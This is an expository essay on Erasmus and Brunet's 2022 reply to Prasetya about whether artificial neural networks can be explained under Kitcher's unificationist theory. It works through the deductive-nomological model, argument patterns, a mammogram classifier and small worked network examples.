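# Erasmus and Brunet's "Interpretability and Unification" (2022)

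## The view the paper defends: complex networks can be explained

*Interpretability and Unification* (2022) is a six-page commentary by the philosophers Adrian Erasmus and Tyler Brunet in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. It is about whether anyone can explain what an artificial neural network does, in the sense that philosophers have worked out for sciences such as physics and biology. A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, and a large one contains so many learned numbers that people often call it a black box. Erasmus and Brunet hold that even these networks can be explained. They defended this view in an earlier article with Eyal Fisher of the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute, and the commentary is a reply to a critic of one thesis in that article.

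The critic, Yunus Prasetya, argued in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022) that neural networks are not explainable if explaining means, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher held, deriving many phenomena from few patterns of argument. Erasmus and Brunet reply that an explanation which unifies less than its rivals is still an explanation. They add that the methods researchers use to make networks easier to understand apply to many networks, and so provide some unification themselves. The journal received their commentary on 14 April 2022 and accepted it four days later, the same day it accepted Prasetya's paper. Prasetya had offered only a "partial reply", which disputed the claim that networks are explainable, and did not address the other half of the earlier article, an account of what it is to interpret a network.

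That article is *What is Interpretability?* by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, which went online in November 2020 and into print in 2021.

### Networks and the supposed trade-off

A neural network consists of simple units called nodes, arranged in successive layers. Each node receives numbers from the nodes before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. The first layer takes in the data (for an image, numbers that encode its pixels), and the last outputs a result, such as a probability for each of several labels. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody picks the weights by hand, and present networks have millions or billions of them.

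Many writers on medical AI assume that accuracy trades off against explainability. Hard diagnostic problems call for complex networks, complex networks are supposedly less explainable, and without an explanation nobody can judge whether a system deserves trust. Erasmus and colleagues think this leads to an odd result: the more accurate a system is, the less anyone can tell whether to trust it, although accuracy ought to count in favour of trust. Some writers conclude that doctors should use simpler models, some look for ways to increase explainability, and others see no special problem because human decision makers raise similar difficulties. Erasmus and colleagues reject the premise that complexity lowers explainability. They also oppose Páez (2020), who argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the explanations on offer in AI are incommensurable with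 those that philosophers of science discuss.

### Four models of explanation

The *explanandum* is what someone wants to explain, here usually the fact that a network gave a certain output. The *explanans* is the set of statements that explain it. Models of explanation differ over how the explanans must connect with the explanandum.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological (DN) model of explanation in 1948. On this model, an explanation is a deductively sound argument, so its premises are true and the explanandum follows from them. At least one premise must be a law of nature, or a law-like statement, that the deduction needs. For example, suppose a steel bearing starts to roll across a flat table. It moves because someone has just brought a magnet close to it and, by law, magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals.

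Hempel's inductive-statistical model replaces the strict law with a statistical one, so that the explanation makes the thing explained probable. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model explains an event by citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. New mechanists explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly produce it, as a textbook does for protein synthesis.

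### The indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues claim that, on all four models, explanation is *indefeasible* by complexity. "Interpretability and Unification" states that adding complexity to an explanation "does not make the phenomenon any less explainable". The claim concerns what counts as an explanation, but the authors accept that a more complex explanation may be worse.

For the DN model the argument is short. Suppose that a law L and a body of evidence E together entail x, the description of the phenomenon:

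L, E ⊢ x

Now replace L with several true laws, L1 to Ln, that jointly entail it. Entailment is transitive, so x still follows:

L1, …, Ln, E ⊢ x

The new premises are laws, the argument is still valid, and the deduction still needs laws because x does not follow from E alone. Both conditions therefore hold for any n. They also hold if we describe the facts in more detail, for example by adding the bearing's distance from the magnet and the friction of the table, along with laws of motion and of magnetic force. The explanation becomes harder to follow but is still a deduction from laws. Even an irrelevant premise, such as that someone hexed the salt before it dissolved, makes a DN explanation worse but does not stop it from being an explanation.

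Erasmus and Brunet argue the same way for the other models. Adding a statistical fact may change the probability of the explanandum, but the inference is still inductive, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

This argument is narrower than the conclusion it has to support. It shows that when a phenomenon already has an explanation, a longer explanans would also serve, but not that a complicated phenomenon has an explanation in the first place. Erasmus and colleagues sometimes state the thesis more broadly, as a claim about the complexity of the phenomenon itself, and for this they need an actual explanation of a complex network.

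### The mammogram classifier

Their example is a network that Lehman and colleagues, at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, described in 2019. It sorts mammograms by breast density, which is an independent risk factor for cancer. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for images, with seventeen convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by one fully connected layer. Of 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, 41,479 were used for training and 8,977 for testing. In testing, the network's classifications matched those of expert radiologists 77% of the time across four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense) and 87% of the time across two (dense and non-dense). In clinical use at the hospital, agreement was 90% and 94%, respectively.

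A DN explanation of why the network put image I in category c would list every weight, the connections between the nodes, and the numbers that encode I. From these one can compute the output, a list of values for the categories. One can then deduce c by adding the premise that the network assigns an image to its most probable category. Erasmus and Brunet treat both this premise and the statement of how the weights produce the output as law-like. The pixel values serve as the evidence. The authors also include the output value c among the premises, which would make the argument circular, but the deduction does not need it.

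Erasmus and colleagues only sketch this deduction. Nobody could hold the full version in mind, but every step is arithmetic, and a network with ten times as many weights would only make the deduction longer. They sketch the other models of explanation more briefly, saying that the training procedure and the data explain inductively why the network is so often right, and that the signals passing between nodes and layers provide a causal or mechanistic explanation.

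### Understanding and interpretation

Erasmus and Brunet argue that when no one can follow an explanation, people lack understanding, not an explanation. They draw on two claims from recent philosophical work: understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it, and it also requires something of the person, which Michael Strevens calls "grasping" and Henk de Regt describes as finding a theory intelligible. An engineer may follow an account of the classifier that a radiologist cannot. Extra premises make a derivation harder to grasp but do not make it invalid. Complexity can therefore prevent understanding but not explanation, so on this view, if greater accuracy requires a trade-off, it is with understanding.

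Erasmus and Brunet call the remedy *interpretation*, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They draw three contrasts among the ways of doing this.

A *total* interpretation changes the original explanation's explanans, its explanandum and the reasoning between them. For example, if an unfamiliar variable v appears throughout an explanation, replacing it everywhere with "radiologically white tissue" gives a total interpretation. A *partial* interpretation keeps some part fixed, most often the explanandum, as in a shorter proof of the same conclusion from the same premises.

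An interpretation is *local* or *global* only relative to another. It is local if it covers only a subset of what the other covers. Erasmus and Brunet give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The full explanation uses the function h(x) = |x| and accounts for the output 1 at both inputs, −1 and 1. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use f(x) = x instead, because |x| = x whenever x > 0. This explanation is simpler because it accounts for the output at 1 but not the one at −1. The popular tool LIME similarly fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single input, for instance to pick out the pixels that contributed most to one mammogram being classified as dense.

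LIME also gives an *approximative* interpretation, which replaces the network's function f with a more understandable function g whose outputs stay close to those of f, for example by keeping the integral of (f(x) − g(x))² small. An *isomorphic* interpretation uses a model that does the same thing in a more familiar form. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, can provide either kind of interpretation. A small tree is easy to read but only roughly matches the network. A tree that matches it more exactly tends to be very large, and its only remaining benefit is whatever people gain from seeing the same process as a tree.

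### Objections to the account

Páez makes the fullest criticism in *Axe the X in XAI*, calling the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes of an output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of those causes. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading, because it would win the argument without addressing what people want from explainable AI. They mean explanations that researchers can state, so the dispute is over whether a true statement of the right form is available.

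Páez denies that complex networks can be explained, partly because no one can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, since many different settings would perform equally well. This objection fails because a trained network has one definite set of weights, even though the training data do not determine it, and anyone who has the file can read it. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes researchers doing so. Chris Olah and colleagues worked out how the image network InceptionV1 detects curves by tracing its connections back from layer to layer, and one of them then built a similar detector by setting the weights by hand. An outsider who can only send queries to a company's system cannot verify its weights, but that is because the company keeps them secret, not because the network is complex.

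Páez's objection about laws is stronger. Hempel denied that a finite conjunction of statements about particular things could be a law, and a list of weights is such a conjunction. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the function these weights define is general in one respect, since it fixes an output for every possible image. But it still describes a single artefact, and Hempel wanted laws to make no reference to particulars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an explanation of a network as nomological only if it appeals to general laws or to universal principles about neural networks, and the weights of one classifier do not meet that test. However, they treat lawfulness as a virtue of explanations, not a requirement. Erasmus and colleagues therefore have a valid derivation of the output from true premises, but it is doubtful whether that derivation is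 "nomological". The same doubt applies to the 2022 commentary, where Erasmus and Brunet again rely on the DN model.

The causal-mechanical and new-mechanist models face a different objection. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a network is an abstract mathematical object. The chip that runs it involves causes, but people want to understand the function, which involves none. Erasmus and colleagues grant that one could describe the hardware, but they prefer to describe only nodes and layers, where Buijsman finds no causes. A DN explanation avoids this objection because it does not have to cite causes.

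Researchers also disagree about the parts of the mechanism. Some systems are so interconnected that no one can break them into components with separate functions. Erasmus and colleagues held that this worry does not apply to neural networks, but Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, maintains that large networks often behave this way. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, but they look for parts that the network acquired in training, and these are often not single neurons or layers. The curve detector in InceptionV1 spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and its discoverers could describe what it does in a few sentences. A diagram of nodes and layers without the weights would be the same before and after training, so it cannot explain what the network has learned.

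Other critics question the separation of explanation from understanding, on which the position depends. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, holds that an explanation must be grounded in fact and also graspable, at least in principle, by people with the right training. On this view, citing the entire model and its history is not an explanation, because no one can take it all in. Räz adds that fitting the DN model is "not useful per se", since some arguments of that form explain badly. Erasmus and colleagues had already answered philosophers who tie explanation to its audience. They argue that even if understanding requires an explanation, it does not follow that an explanation must produce understanding. This is correct, but it refutes only one argument for requiring graspability. Their main case against the requirement itself is that the four models of explanation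 do not include it, and Räz does not accept the DN model as a guide.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". They observe that computer scientists who work on interpretability want to understand a model, and don't start with an explanation that they then try to simplify. For Erasmus and colleagues, "interpreting a network" is shorthand for interpreting an explanation that involves it. That could describe someone who has the network's weights, but it fits poorly when a researcher applies LIME to a system knowing only its inputs and outputs, because nobody need have an earlier explanation in that case.

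Prasetya raised none of these difficulties and accepted the indefeasibility thesis for all four models. Prasetya praised the strategy of borrowing from the philosophy of science but objected that the authors had left out a fifth influential model.

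## Kitcher's theory of unification and Prasetya's objection

The fifth model is unificationism, the view that scientists explain by bringing many phenomena under few principles. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that we must accept as brute facts. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), took Friedman's argument to suggest deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few premises as possible. He kept this idea but, instead of premises, counted the *patterns* of reasoning that scientists use again and again.

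For Kitcher, a derivation is an acceptable explanation only if it belongs to the set of derivations that best organises the statements science accepts at the time, whereas on the DN model one can tell whether an argument explains its conclusion by examining that argument alone. Kitcher calls the accepted statements K and the best set of derivations the *explanatory store*, or E(K).

### Argument patterns

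Kitcher builds argument patterns from ordinary sentences, such as "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia". Replacing some of a sentence's non-logical terms with dummy letters gives a *schematic sentence*, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter. In this example, the name of an allele may replace A and the name of a trait may replace P. A *schematic argument* is a sequence of schematic sentences, and a *classification* specifies which of them are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules. An *argument pattern* consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification.

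The simplest pattern in Kitcher's chapter comes from nineteenth-century chemistry, and he names it after John Dalton. It answers the question of why a compound of two substances always contains them in the same ratio by weight:

1. There is a compound Z in which p atoms of X combine with q atoms of Y.
2. The atomic weight of X is x, and the atomic weight of Y is y.
3. The weight ratio of X to Y in Z is px : qy.

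Names of substances replace X, Y and Z, and numbers replace the other letters. Lines 1 and 2 are premises, and line 3 follows from them. For water, with two hydrogen atoms of weight 1 and one oxygen atom of weight 16, the ratio is 2 : 16, or 1 : 8. For carbon dioxide, with one carbon atom of weight 12 and two oxygen atoms, it is 12 : 32, or 3 : 8. Both derivations *instantiate* the pattern. Each has the same number of lines as the pattern, and each line is the matching schematic sentence, filled in according to the filling instructions, with the role that the classification gives it.

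Patterns differ in *stringency*, which is how hard their conditions are to meet. The loosest patterns fit any argument, and the strictest fit only one. Kitcher gives a rule for comparing patterns that share a classification and a logical form. One is stricter than the other if it is no looser anywhere and, in at least one place, either allows a narrower choice of terms or has a fixed term where the other has a dummy letter.

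### Unifying power and the explanatory store

A derivation is *acceptable relative to K* if every step is deductively valid and every premise belongs to K. There are many ways to derive some members of K from others, and Kitcher calls each set of such derivations a *systematization* of K. A *generating set* for a systematization is a set of patterns such that every derivation in the systematization fits at least one of them.

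Generating sets must also be *complete*, which means that if a pattern is in the set, the systematization has to include every acceptable derivation that fits it. Otherwise people could apply patterns selectively. For example, Kitcher considers it incoherent to explain the path of Mars with a pattern, admit that the same pattern yields the path of Venus, and yet deny that the derivation for Venus explains anything.

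The *unifying power* of a complete generating set rises with the number of conclusions that the derivations reach and with the stringency of the patterns, and it falls with the number of patterns. Without the demand for stringency, unification would be too easy, because a few very loose patterns could cover everything. Kitcher picks the best complete generating set for each acceptable systematization and then compares these sets. E(K) is the systematization whose set has the most unifying power.

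Kitcher gives no rule for weighing the three factors against each other, and he accepts that for some bodies of belief there may be no fact about which systematization is best. His rule for comparing sets of patterns covers only the easy cases, in which one set is better because it does at least as well as the other on all three factors and better on at least one. He hopes that when the factors conflict, scientists can always find another set that combines the merits of both rivals, but he says he does not know whether this is true.

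### Prasetya's argument

Prasetya first claims that explanation comes in degrees on this model. One set of patterns can unify more than another and so explain more, and any limit on how many premises a unifying set may have would be arbitrary. There can still be clear cases, such as the success of Newtonian mechanics, where people can derive the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides from the laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Prasetya cites Kitcher's remark about indeterminacy in support, but that remark is about how to weigh the three factors. Kitcher sets no minimum of unifying power, since E(K) is whichever systematization ranks highest.

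The next premise is that two of the factors depend on complexity. When a set of patterns covers more kinds of phenomena, the explananda are more complex and the explanation is better. When people need more kinds of premises, the explanans is more complex and the explanation is worse. If so, complexity can make something less explainable, and the indefeasibility thesis is false.

Prasetya then applies the measure to the mammogram classifier, treating one run of the network, from image to prediction, as one argument. The nodes of the first layer correspond to dummy letters, and only numbers that encode pixels may replace them, so the premises are stringent. The classifier does badly on the other two factors. It covers a narrow range of phenomena, because Lehman and colleagues designed it only to classify images of breast tissue. It also needs a vast number of schematic premises, because Prasetya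 counts the information about all the weights among them.

Lehman and colleagues did not report the number of weights. PyTorch, a widely used software library, includes an implementation of the same design called *resnet18*. Its documentation lists 11,689,512 parameters and 1.81 billion arithmetic operations per image. That version sorts images into 1,000 categories. With four categories, the last layer would be smaller, and the network would have about 11.2 million parameters.

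Prasetya allows one exception, since a smaller set of principles might yield the weights themselves. Chemists did something like this for the Dalton pattern when they derived the formulas of compounds from rules about valence, and later derived those rules from the structure of atoms. A network's final weights can likewise be derived from the starting weights, the rule for adjusting them, and the training images in their order. But the premises would then include every pixel of the training mammograms, and there are far more pixels than weights, so this derivation makes the problem worse if unification is judged by counting premises.

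Prasetya concludes that the classifier cannot give unifying explanations, and that the same holds for AI systems in general, because they do not produce their outputs from small sets of principles.

### Counting premises and counting patterns

On Kitcher's measure, unification decreases as the number of argument patterns increases, and a pattern with eleven million premises is still one pattern. Prasetya first states the condition in Kitcher's terms, as a small number of argument patterns, but then counts kinds of premises when arguing that the condition is sensitive to complexity. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of the objection closer to Kitcher's theory, in which one Newtonian pattern covers many systems but neural networks may require a separate pattern for every trained model.

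Whether they do depends on how one writes the weights into the pattern. Neither Prasetya nor Erasmus and Brunet discussed this, and the worked example and assessment below are not taken from their exchange.

Imagine a tiny network with two inputs, two nodes in a middle layer and two output nodes. For some image the inputs are x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. The middle nodes compute:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) = max(0, 1) = 1

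h2 = max(0, −x1 + 3x2) = max(0, 1) = 1

Here "max(0, …)" means that a node passes on zero in place of a negative sum. The output nodes then compute:

score for "dense" = 2h1 + h2 = 3

score for "not dense" = h1 + h2 = 2

The network outputs the label with the higher score, which is "dense". Its eight weights are 1, −1, −1, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

One way to turn this derivation into a pattern is to keep the weights and replace only the inputs with dummy letters. The first line of the calculation is then h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), and the pattern gives this network's output for any image. It does not fit a network with other weights, so a hundred trained networks would need a hundred patterns, which is the situation Freeborn describes.

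The alternative is to replace the weights with dummy letters as well. The line becomes h1 = max(0, a·x1 + b·x2), with the instruction to replace a and b with the weights on the two connections into that node. The same pattern then fits every network of this shape, whatever its task. Suppose a second network tells cats from dogs and has the weights 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0 and 2. Given the same inputs, its middle nodes produce 3 and 1, its scores are 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the same sequence of lines ends in the output "cat".

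This pattern is less stringent because it has dummy letters where the other has fixed numbers. Kitcher's comparison rule does not determine whether to prefer many strict patterns or one looser pattern, since the first option is more stringent but uses more patterns.

Kitcher's examples favour the looser pattern. In his pattern for Mendel's genetics, a single line lists the genotypes of everyone in a family tree, however large, with a dummy letter for each individual. A later version, which adds molecular biology, has a line for each allele's DNA sequence with a dummy letter for every base, and a gene can have thousands of bases. Kitcher does not write a new pattern for each family or gene, and he does not count a long list against the pattern that contains it.

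Newtonian explanations work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes how to derive the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the present position and velocity of each. The mass of Mars is as particular to Mars as a weight is to its network. A pattern that included this mass would be stricter than the general one, but then every planet would need its own pattern and much of the unification would be lost. Prasetya treats masses, positions and velocities as replacements for dummy letters and counts only Newton's laws as the principles. By the same standard, the weights are replacements for dummy letters, and the principles are the few rules by which nodes compute.

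Prasetya had a reason for treating the weights differently, since Erasmus and colleagues had classed them as law-like in their DN explanation. But Erasmus and colleagues could instead have classed the weights, like the pixels, as particular facts, and the rules for computing, which all networks of a given shape share, as law-like.

In a footnote, Prasetya considers a different reply, that one could join all the weights into a single long premise, and rejects it as gerrymandering. This is fair if one is counting premises. Friedman faced the same problem with laws, since joining four unrelated laws with "and" would seem to turn them into one. He answered that a conjunction is not a single law if people can have separate grounds for accepting its parts. Anyone with the network's file can read each weight separately, so by this test a list of weights is many facts. On Kitcher's count, however,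 nobody needs to join the weights, because separate premises can belong to one pattern. The gerrymandering Kitcher forbids is disguising two patterns as one, for example by inventing a predicate for anything either hexed or made of sodium chloride. Replacing a letter with the weight on a given connection involves no such predicate.

Differences in depth are harder to accommodate. A derivation must have as many lines as its pattern, so if each layer has its own lines, a network with one middle layer and a network with seventeen cannot share a pattern. Kitcher's pattern for why related groups of organisms share a trait suggests a way around this. It has six lines but covers lineages of any length, because its classification permits mathematical induction from one ancestor to the next. A pattern for networks could likewise include a single statement of how each layer depends on the previous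 one, which people could apply as often as necessary. This would sacrifice more stringency, since Kitcher counts a pattern as stricter when it spells out intermediate steps and so excludes some derivations.

These losses of stringency make a better version of Prasetya's objection possible. Newton's laws exclude most conceivable orbits, whatever the masses of the bodies, but the shape of a large network excludes very little. Freeborn cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which modern networks learned random labels without error. So with dummy letters for the weights, the pattern hardly limits which outputs go with which inputs. That depends almost entirely on the millions of numbers that replace the letters. Kitcher wanted stringent patterns so that derivations of the same pattern would be genuinely alike, but two networks of the same shape may have little in common beyond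 the arithmetic. However, this objection is about stringency, the one factor on which Prasetya thought the classifier did well.

### Explaining a network and explaining with a network

The exchange also conflated explaining why the network gave the output "dense" for a certain image with explaining why the woman's breast tissue is dense. Erasmus and colleagues claimed to explain the first, but Prasetya's point about narrow range depends on the second.

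People can derive facts about planets and tides from Newtonian mechanics, and those facts make up the theory's range. In asking what range of conclusions one can derive from the classifier, Prasetya gives the classifier the role of the theory and breast tissue the role of the planets. The classifier is certainly narrow as a theory, since it only assigns tissue to one of four categories.

When we ask why a network gave its output, the network is the thing we are explaining, like Mars when we use Newton's laws to explain its orbit. Nobody objects to that explanation on the grounds that Mars does only a few things. The relevant measure is how much the argument pattern covers, and a pattern with dummy letters for the weights also covers networks of the same shape that sort animals or vehicles.

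Even with the weights fixed, the pattern yields a conclusion for every mammogram in the study. Kitcher's definition refers to the size of the set of conclusions, and this set is large. Prasetya asks instead for many *kinds* of phenomena. Kitcher gives this reading some support when he writes that understanding comes from seeing common patterns in situations that at first appeared different. Erasmus and Brunet grant that a description of a network will sometimes explain only that network's outputs. But this limitation comes from fixing the weights, and would be the same if the network had a thousand different tasks.

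The classifier does fail to explain facts about breast tissue, but not because of its complexity. Deriving that the tissue is dense from the network's label "dense" requires the premise that the network is always right. Scientists do not accept that premise, because the network sometimes disagreed with expert radiologists, so the derivation is not acceptable relative to K.

Even with a perfect classifier, the derivation would run in the wrong direction. Kitcher discusses a similar case, deriving a tower's height from the length of its shadow. He excludes this derivation from E(K) because scientists already have a general pattern for deriving objects' sizes from how they originated and what has happened to them since. A pattern based on shadows would add to the number of patterns without adding any conclusions. A mammogram is an X-ray shadow of the tissue, and the tissue's density explains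 the image. Reducing the classifier from eleven million weights to eight would not make it any better at explaining why the tissue is dense.

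## First reply: a less unifying explanation is still an explanation

Erasmus and Brunet do not dispute Prasetya's count of premises. They grant that a description of a network can add a huge number of premises to a derivation without adding a correspondingly wide range of conclusions, and that the set of patterns may then unify less. They deny that the derivations stop being explanations. Their argument has six steps:

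1. Being an explanation differs from being a good, satisfying or understandable one.
2. Every explanation in Kitcher's sense is a deductive argument and therefore a DN explanation, and Prasetya accepts the indefeasibility thesis for DN explanations.
3. If someone makes a derivation in E(K) more complex, it no longer fits its old pattern. It fits a longer one, with more schematic sentences and more filling instructions.
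4. The longer derivation may therefore fall outside E(K) and belong only to a less unifying set, Σ(K).
5. Σ(K) still unifies K to some extent.
6. A derivation is acceptable as an explanation if it belongs to a set that unifies K, so the longer derivation still explains.

Much of this is right. Nobody in the exchange denies that an explanation can be bad. Adding lines to a derivation does put it under a new pattern, and Kitcher sets no minimum unifying power for Σ(K). Only the step about DN explanation and the last step are doubtful.

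### The best set, or any set that unifies

For Kitcher, a valid derivation from accepted premises is an acceptable explanation only if it belongs to the explanatory store E(K), the set of derivations that *best* unifies K. He writes that successful explanations "earn that title" by belonging to this store. Erasmus and Brunet omit "best" and ask only that the derivation belong to "a set of derivations that unifies K". They therefore take membership in E(K) to determine only how far a derivation advances understanding, whereas Kitcher takes it to determine whether the derivation explains at all.

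Erasmus and Brunet support the step about DN explanation with Kitcher's remark that "in a certain sense, all explanation is deductive". Kitcher is discussing probability when he makes it. Suppose each electron in a beam has a 0.9 probability of bouncing off a barrier and a 0.1 probability of passing through. Physicists can explain why the probabilities have these values by deducing them from quantum mechanics. In Kitcher's view, though, nothing explains why one particular electron passed through while another bounced. His remark therefore restricts what counts as an explanation, and doesn't imply that every deduction is one.

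A DN explanation also needs a law, and Kitcher suggests that laws are the universal premises that occur in explanatory derivations. So on his theory, one must know that a derivation explains before one can count its general premises as laws. Erasmus and Brunet argue in the opposite direction, from the DN form of the longer derivation to the conclusion that it is an explanation. Prasetya's concession does not help them, since it concerned what counts as an explanation for Hempel, not for Kitcher. Páez fairly describes this part of the paper when he calls their discussion of unification "parasitic" on their earlier defence of DN explanation.

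### Hexed salt, the tower and its shadow

Kitcher needs the strict condition to exclude derivations that fit Hempel's model but explain nothing. In one example, a magician hexes some table salt, someone puts it in water, and it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so it follows from true premises that this salt dissolves.

Chemists can derive the dissolving of salt from the molecular composition of salt and water and the breaking and forming of bonds. This pattern of derivation works for both hexed and unhexed salt. A set that contains the hexing derivation either lacks the chemical pattern, and so doesn't cover unhexed salt, or contains both patterns, and so uses one more than it needs. Either way, it unifies less than E(K), so the hexing derivation is not in E(K) and does not explain why the salt dissolves.

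If we add the hexing pattern to E(K), along with every derivation that fits it, the enlarged set unifies K almost as well as E(K) does, and it contains the hexing derivation. Under Erasmus and Brunet's weaker condition, the hex would therefore explain why the salt dissolved. One can do the same with any valid derivation from accepted premises, so their condition adds nothing to the requirements that a derivation be valid and its premises accepted.

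The tower example shows how much Kitcher relies on the strict condition. Suppose a tower casts a 40-metre shadow when the sun is 37 degrees above the horizon. Its height is then 40 × tan 37°, or about 30 metres, but the shadow does not explain why the tower is that high. Adding a shadow pattern to E(K) would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the pattern based on objects' origins with it would lose some, because unlit objects cast no shadow.

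Someone who defends explaining a tower's height by its shadow could, if the tower is unlit, appeal to the shadow it *would* cast. Kitcher extends this idea to other objects. The lining of an embryo's gut would cast a shadow if someone unrolled it and shone a light on it, and a DNA molecule would produce an absorption pattern if someone coated and irradiated it. To cover every object, the pattern would need a predicate that joins all these dispositions with "or", and he rejects such a predicate as gerrymandered. He would not need this argument if a derivation could explain by belonging to a slightly less unifying set.

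A variant of the salt example bears on the indefeasibility thesis. If hexing takes only a muttered incantation, all salt is *hexable*. The premise that hexable salt dissolves in water then covers every sample, so one can derive the dissolving from it. Kitcher still excludes this derivation, because he holds that redundant premises and idle clauses should be removed. Adding a little irrelevant complexity to a derivation that explains has therefore produced one that Kitcher calls nonexplanatory.

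This does not refute the thesis as officially worded, which is only that the *phenomenon* remains explainable, because chemists still have the shorter derivation. But nobody has a shorter derivation of a network's exact output. Erasmus and Brunet also say that added complexity never turns explanations into non-explanations, and on Kitcher's theory the hexable salt is a counterexample to that claim.

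### Woodward's dilemma

James Woodward describes a problem with Kitcher's strictness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On what Woodward calls the "winner-take-all" conception, only the most unifying set explains. Galileo's law then explains nothing about falling bodies, because Newton's mechanics unifies more, and Newton's mechanics explains nothing either, because general relativity unifies more still. If less unifying sets also explain, only less well, Galileo's law still explains something. But then the hex explains a little of why the salt dissolved, and birth control pills explain a little of why a man who took them did not become pregnant. We want a threshold that excludes such derivations and a way to rank explanations above it, and Woodward argues that unificationism cannot easily provide both.

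Erasmus and Brunet do not mention the dilemma, but their reply commits them to counting the bad derivations as explanations. This is at least consistent with their 2021 article, which already accepted DN explanations with irrelevant premises added. But they must then accept that the shadow explains the tower's height, and that a perfectly reliable classifier's label "dense" explains why a woman's breast tissue is dense. Calling a network explainable would mean little more than that its output follows from accepted premises, which is less than people want when they ask for explainable medical AI.

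Erasmus and Brunet already had a possible threshold. In the 2021 article, Erasmus and colleagues discuss Woodward's theory, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if other things had been different. They grant that the theory may help with irrelevance, but decline to make it a test of explainability because it also requires explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying". The part about differences would have helped them, because it rules out the hex but allows explanations that cite a network's pixels and weights, however many weights there are. Salt dissolves with or without the hex, whereas large enough changes to the pixels or weights change the network's output.

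### What favours the reply

Their best evidence is Galileo's law, which physics teachers do use to explain how stones fall. Kitcher can partly answer this, because he allows people to answer a why-question with *part* of a derivation in E(K). Physicists can derive from Newton's laws that bodies near the ground fall with almost constant acceleration, and then derive the fall of a given stone. Someone who gives only the last steps has given part of that longer derivation, so the explanation does not need its own, less unifying set of derivations.

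Kitcher also admits that we often accept explanations from Newtonian dynamics, although its premises conflict with our present beliefs. This relaxes the rule, which he calls an idealization, that premises must come from K, but not the demand for the best set. His remark that the derivation about hexable salt is "not as badly nonexplanatory" as the one about hexed salt doesn't help much either, because he is comparing two failed explanations, and both remain outside E(K).

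Kitcher's account of how sciences grow further supports this reply. Early geneticists started from the premise that organisms with certain genes have certain traits. Molecular biologists later set out to derive this premise from DNA sequences, the proteins that cells make from them, and facts about cells and embryos. Kitcher calls this *explanation extension*. The longer derivation is far more complex, and biologists know too little to complete it in most cases, though sickle-cell anemia is among those where they have come closest. Yet Kitcher regards such extensions as progress. He says that deriving the valence rules from atomic structure likewise deepened chemists' understanding.

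Prasetya is wrong to treat extra kinds of premises as a loss in themselves. The original argument for the indefeasibility thesis replaced one law with several that entail it, and an extension has the same form. Kitcher welcomes added premises when they let scientists derive something they previously had to assume, using patterns that also apply elsewhere, and he discards premises that are idle. The weights of a network are not idle, because they let us derive its tendency to label such images "dense", which we would otherwise have to assume.

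This suggests a stronger reply than the one Erasmus and Brunet gave. The hexing derivation fails because chemistry already yields its conclusion. No rival pattern yields the exact outputs of the mammogram classifier, so a set without the network's derivations would lose thousands of conclusions. Those derivations may therefore belong in E(K), especially if one pattern covers every network of the same shape. Kitcher's theory does not settle this, because it gives no rule for weighing extra conclusions against an extra or looser pattern. But Erasmus and Brunet moved the derivations to a less unifying set without first asking whether anything better would replace them.

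### Theories and single explanations

Later in the commentary, Erasmus and Brunet make a different claim, that Kitcher's unificationism assesses "the quality of theories" and is not an account of individual explanations in the way the other four models are. If so, Prasetya has no counterexample, because the indefeasibility thesis is about individual explanations.

This is partly true. Kitcher says that one cannot appreciate the worth of explanations by taking them one at a time, and Prasetya attaches degrees of explanation to sets of patterns. But judging a derivation by the set it belongs to is still judging the derivation. Kitcher uses the whole store to decide that one account of the salt explains and another does not, and he presents these verdicts as solutions to problems that defeated Hempel.

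The claim that unificationism has no standard for single derivations is also hard to reconcile with the first reply, on which a derivation from Σ(K) is acceptable "by the unificationist's lights". Without such a standard, unificationism gives no grounds for accepting this derivation. The claim and the reply can therefore be offered only as alternatives. If Kitcher's theory does have a standard for single derivations, the reply relies on the lenient reading of membership, which is not Kitcher's. If it doesn't, single derivations have to be judged by the DN model, which means setting unificationism aside as an account of what an explanation is.

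### Objective understanding

One claim is that complexity harms only understanding, which depends partly on the person. Prasetya replied that unificationists also recognise an *objective* understanding, which science achieves by systematizing beliefs efficiently, regardless of who can follow the result. Schrödinger's equation is harder to follow than Newton's law of gravitation because it requires partial derivatives, but that difficulty is subjective and does not count against the equation.

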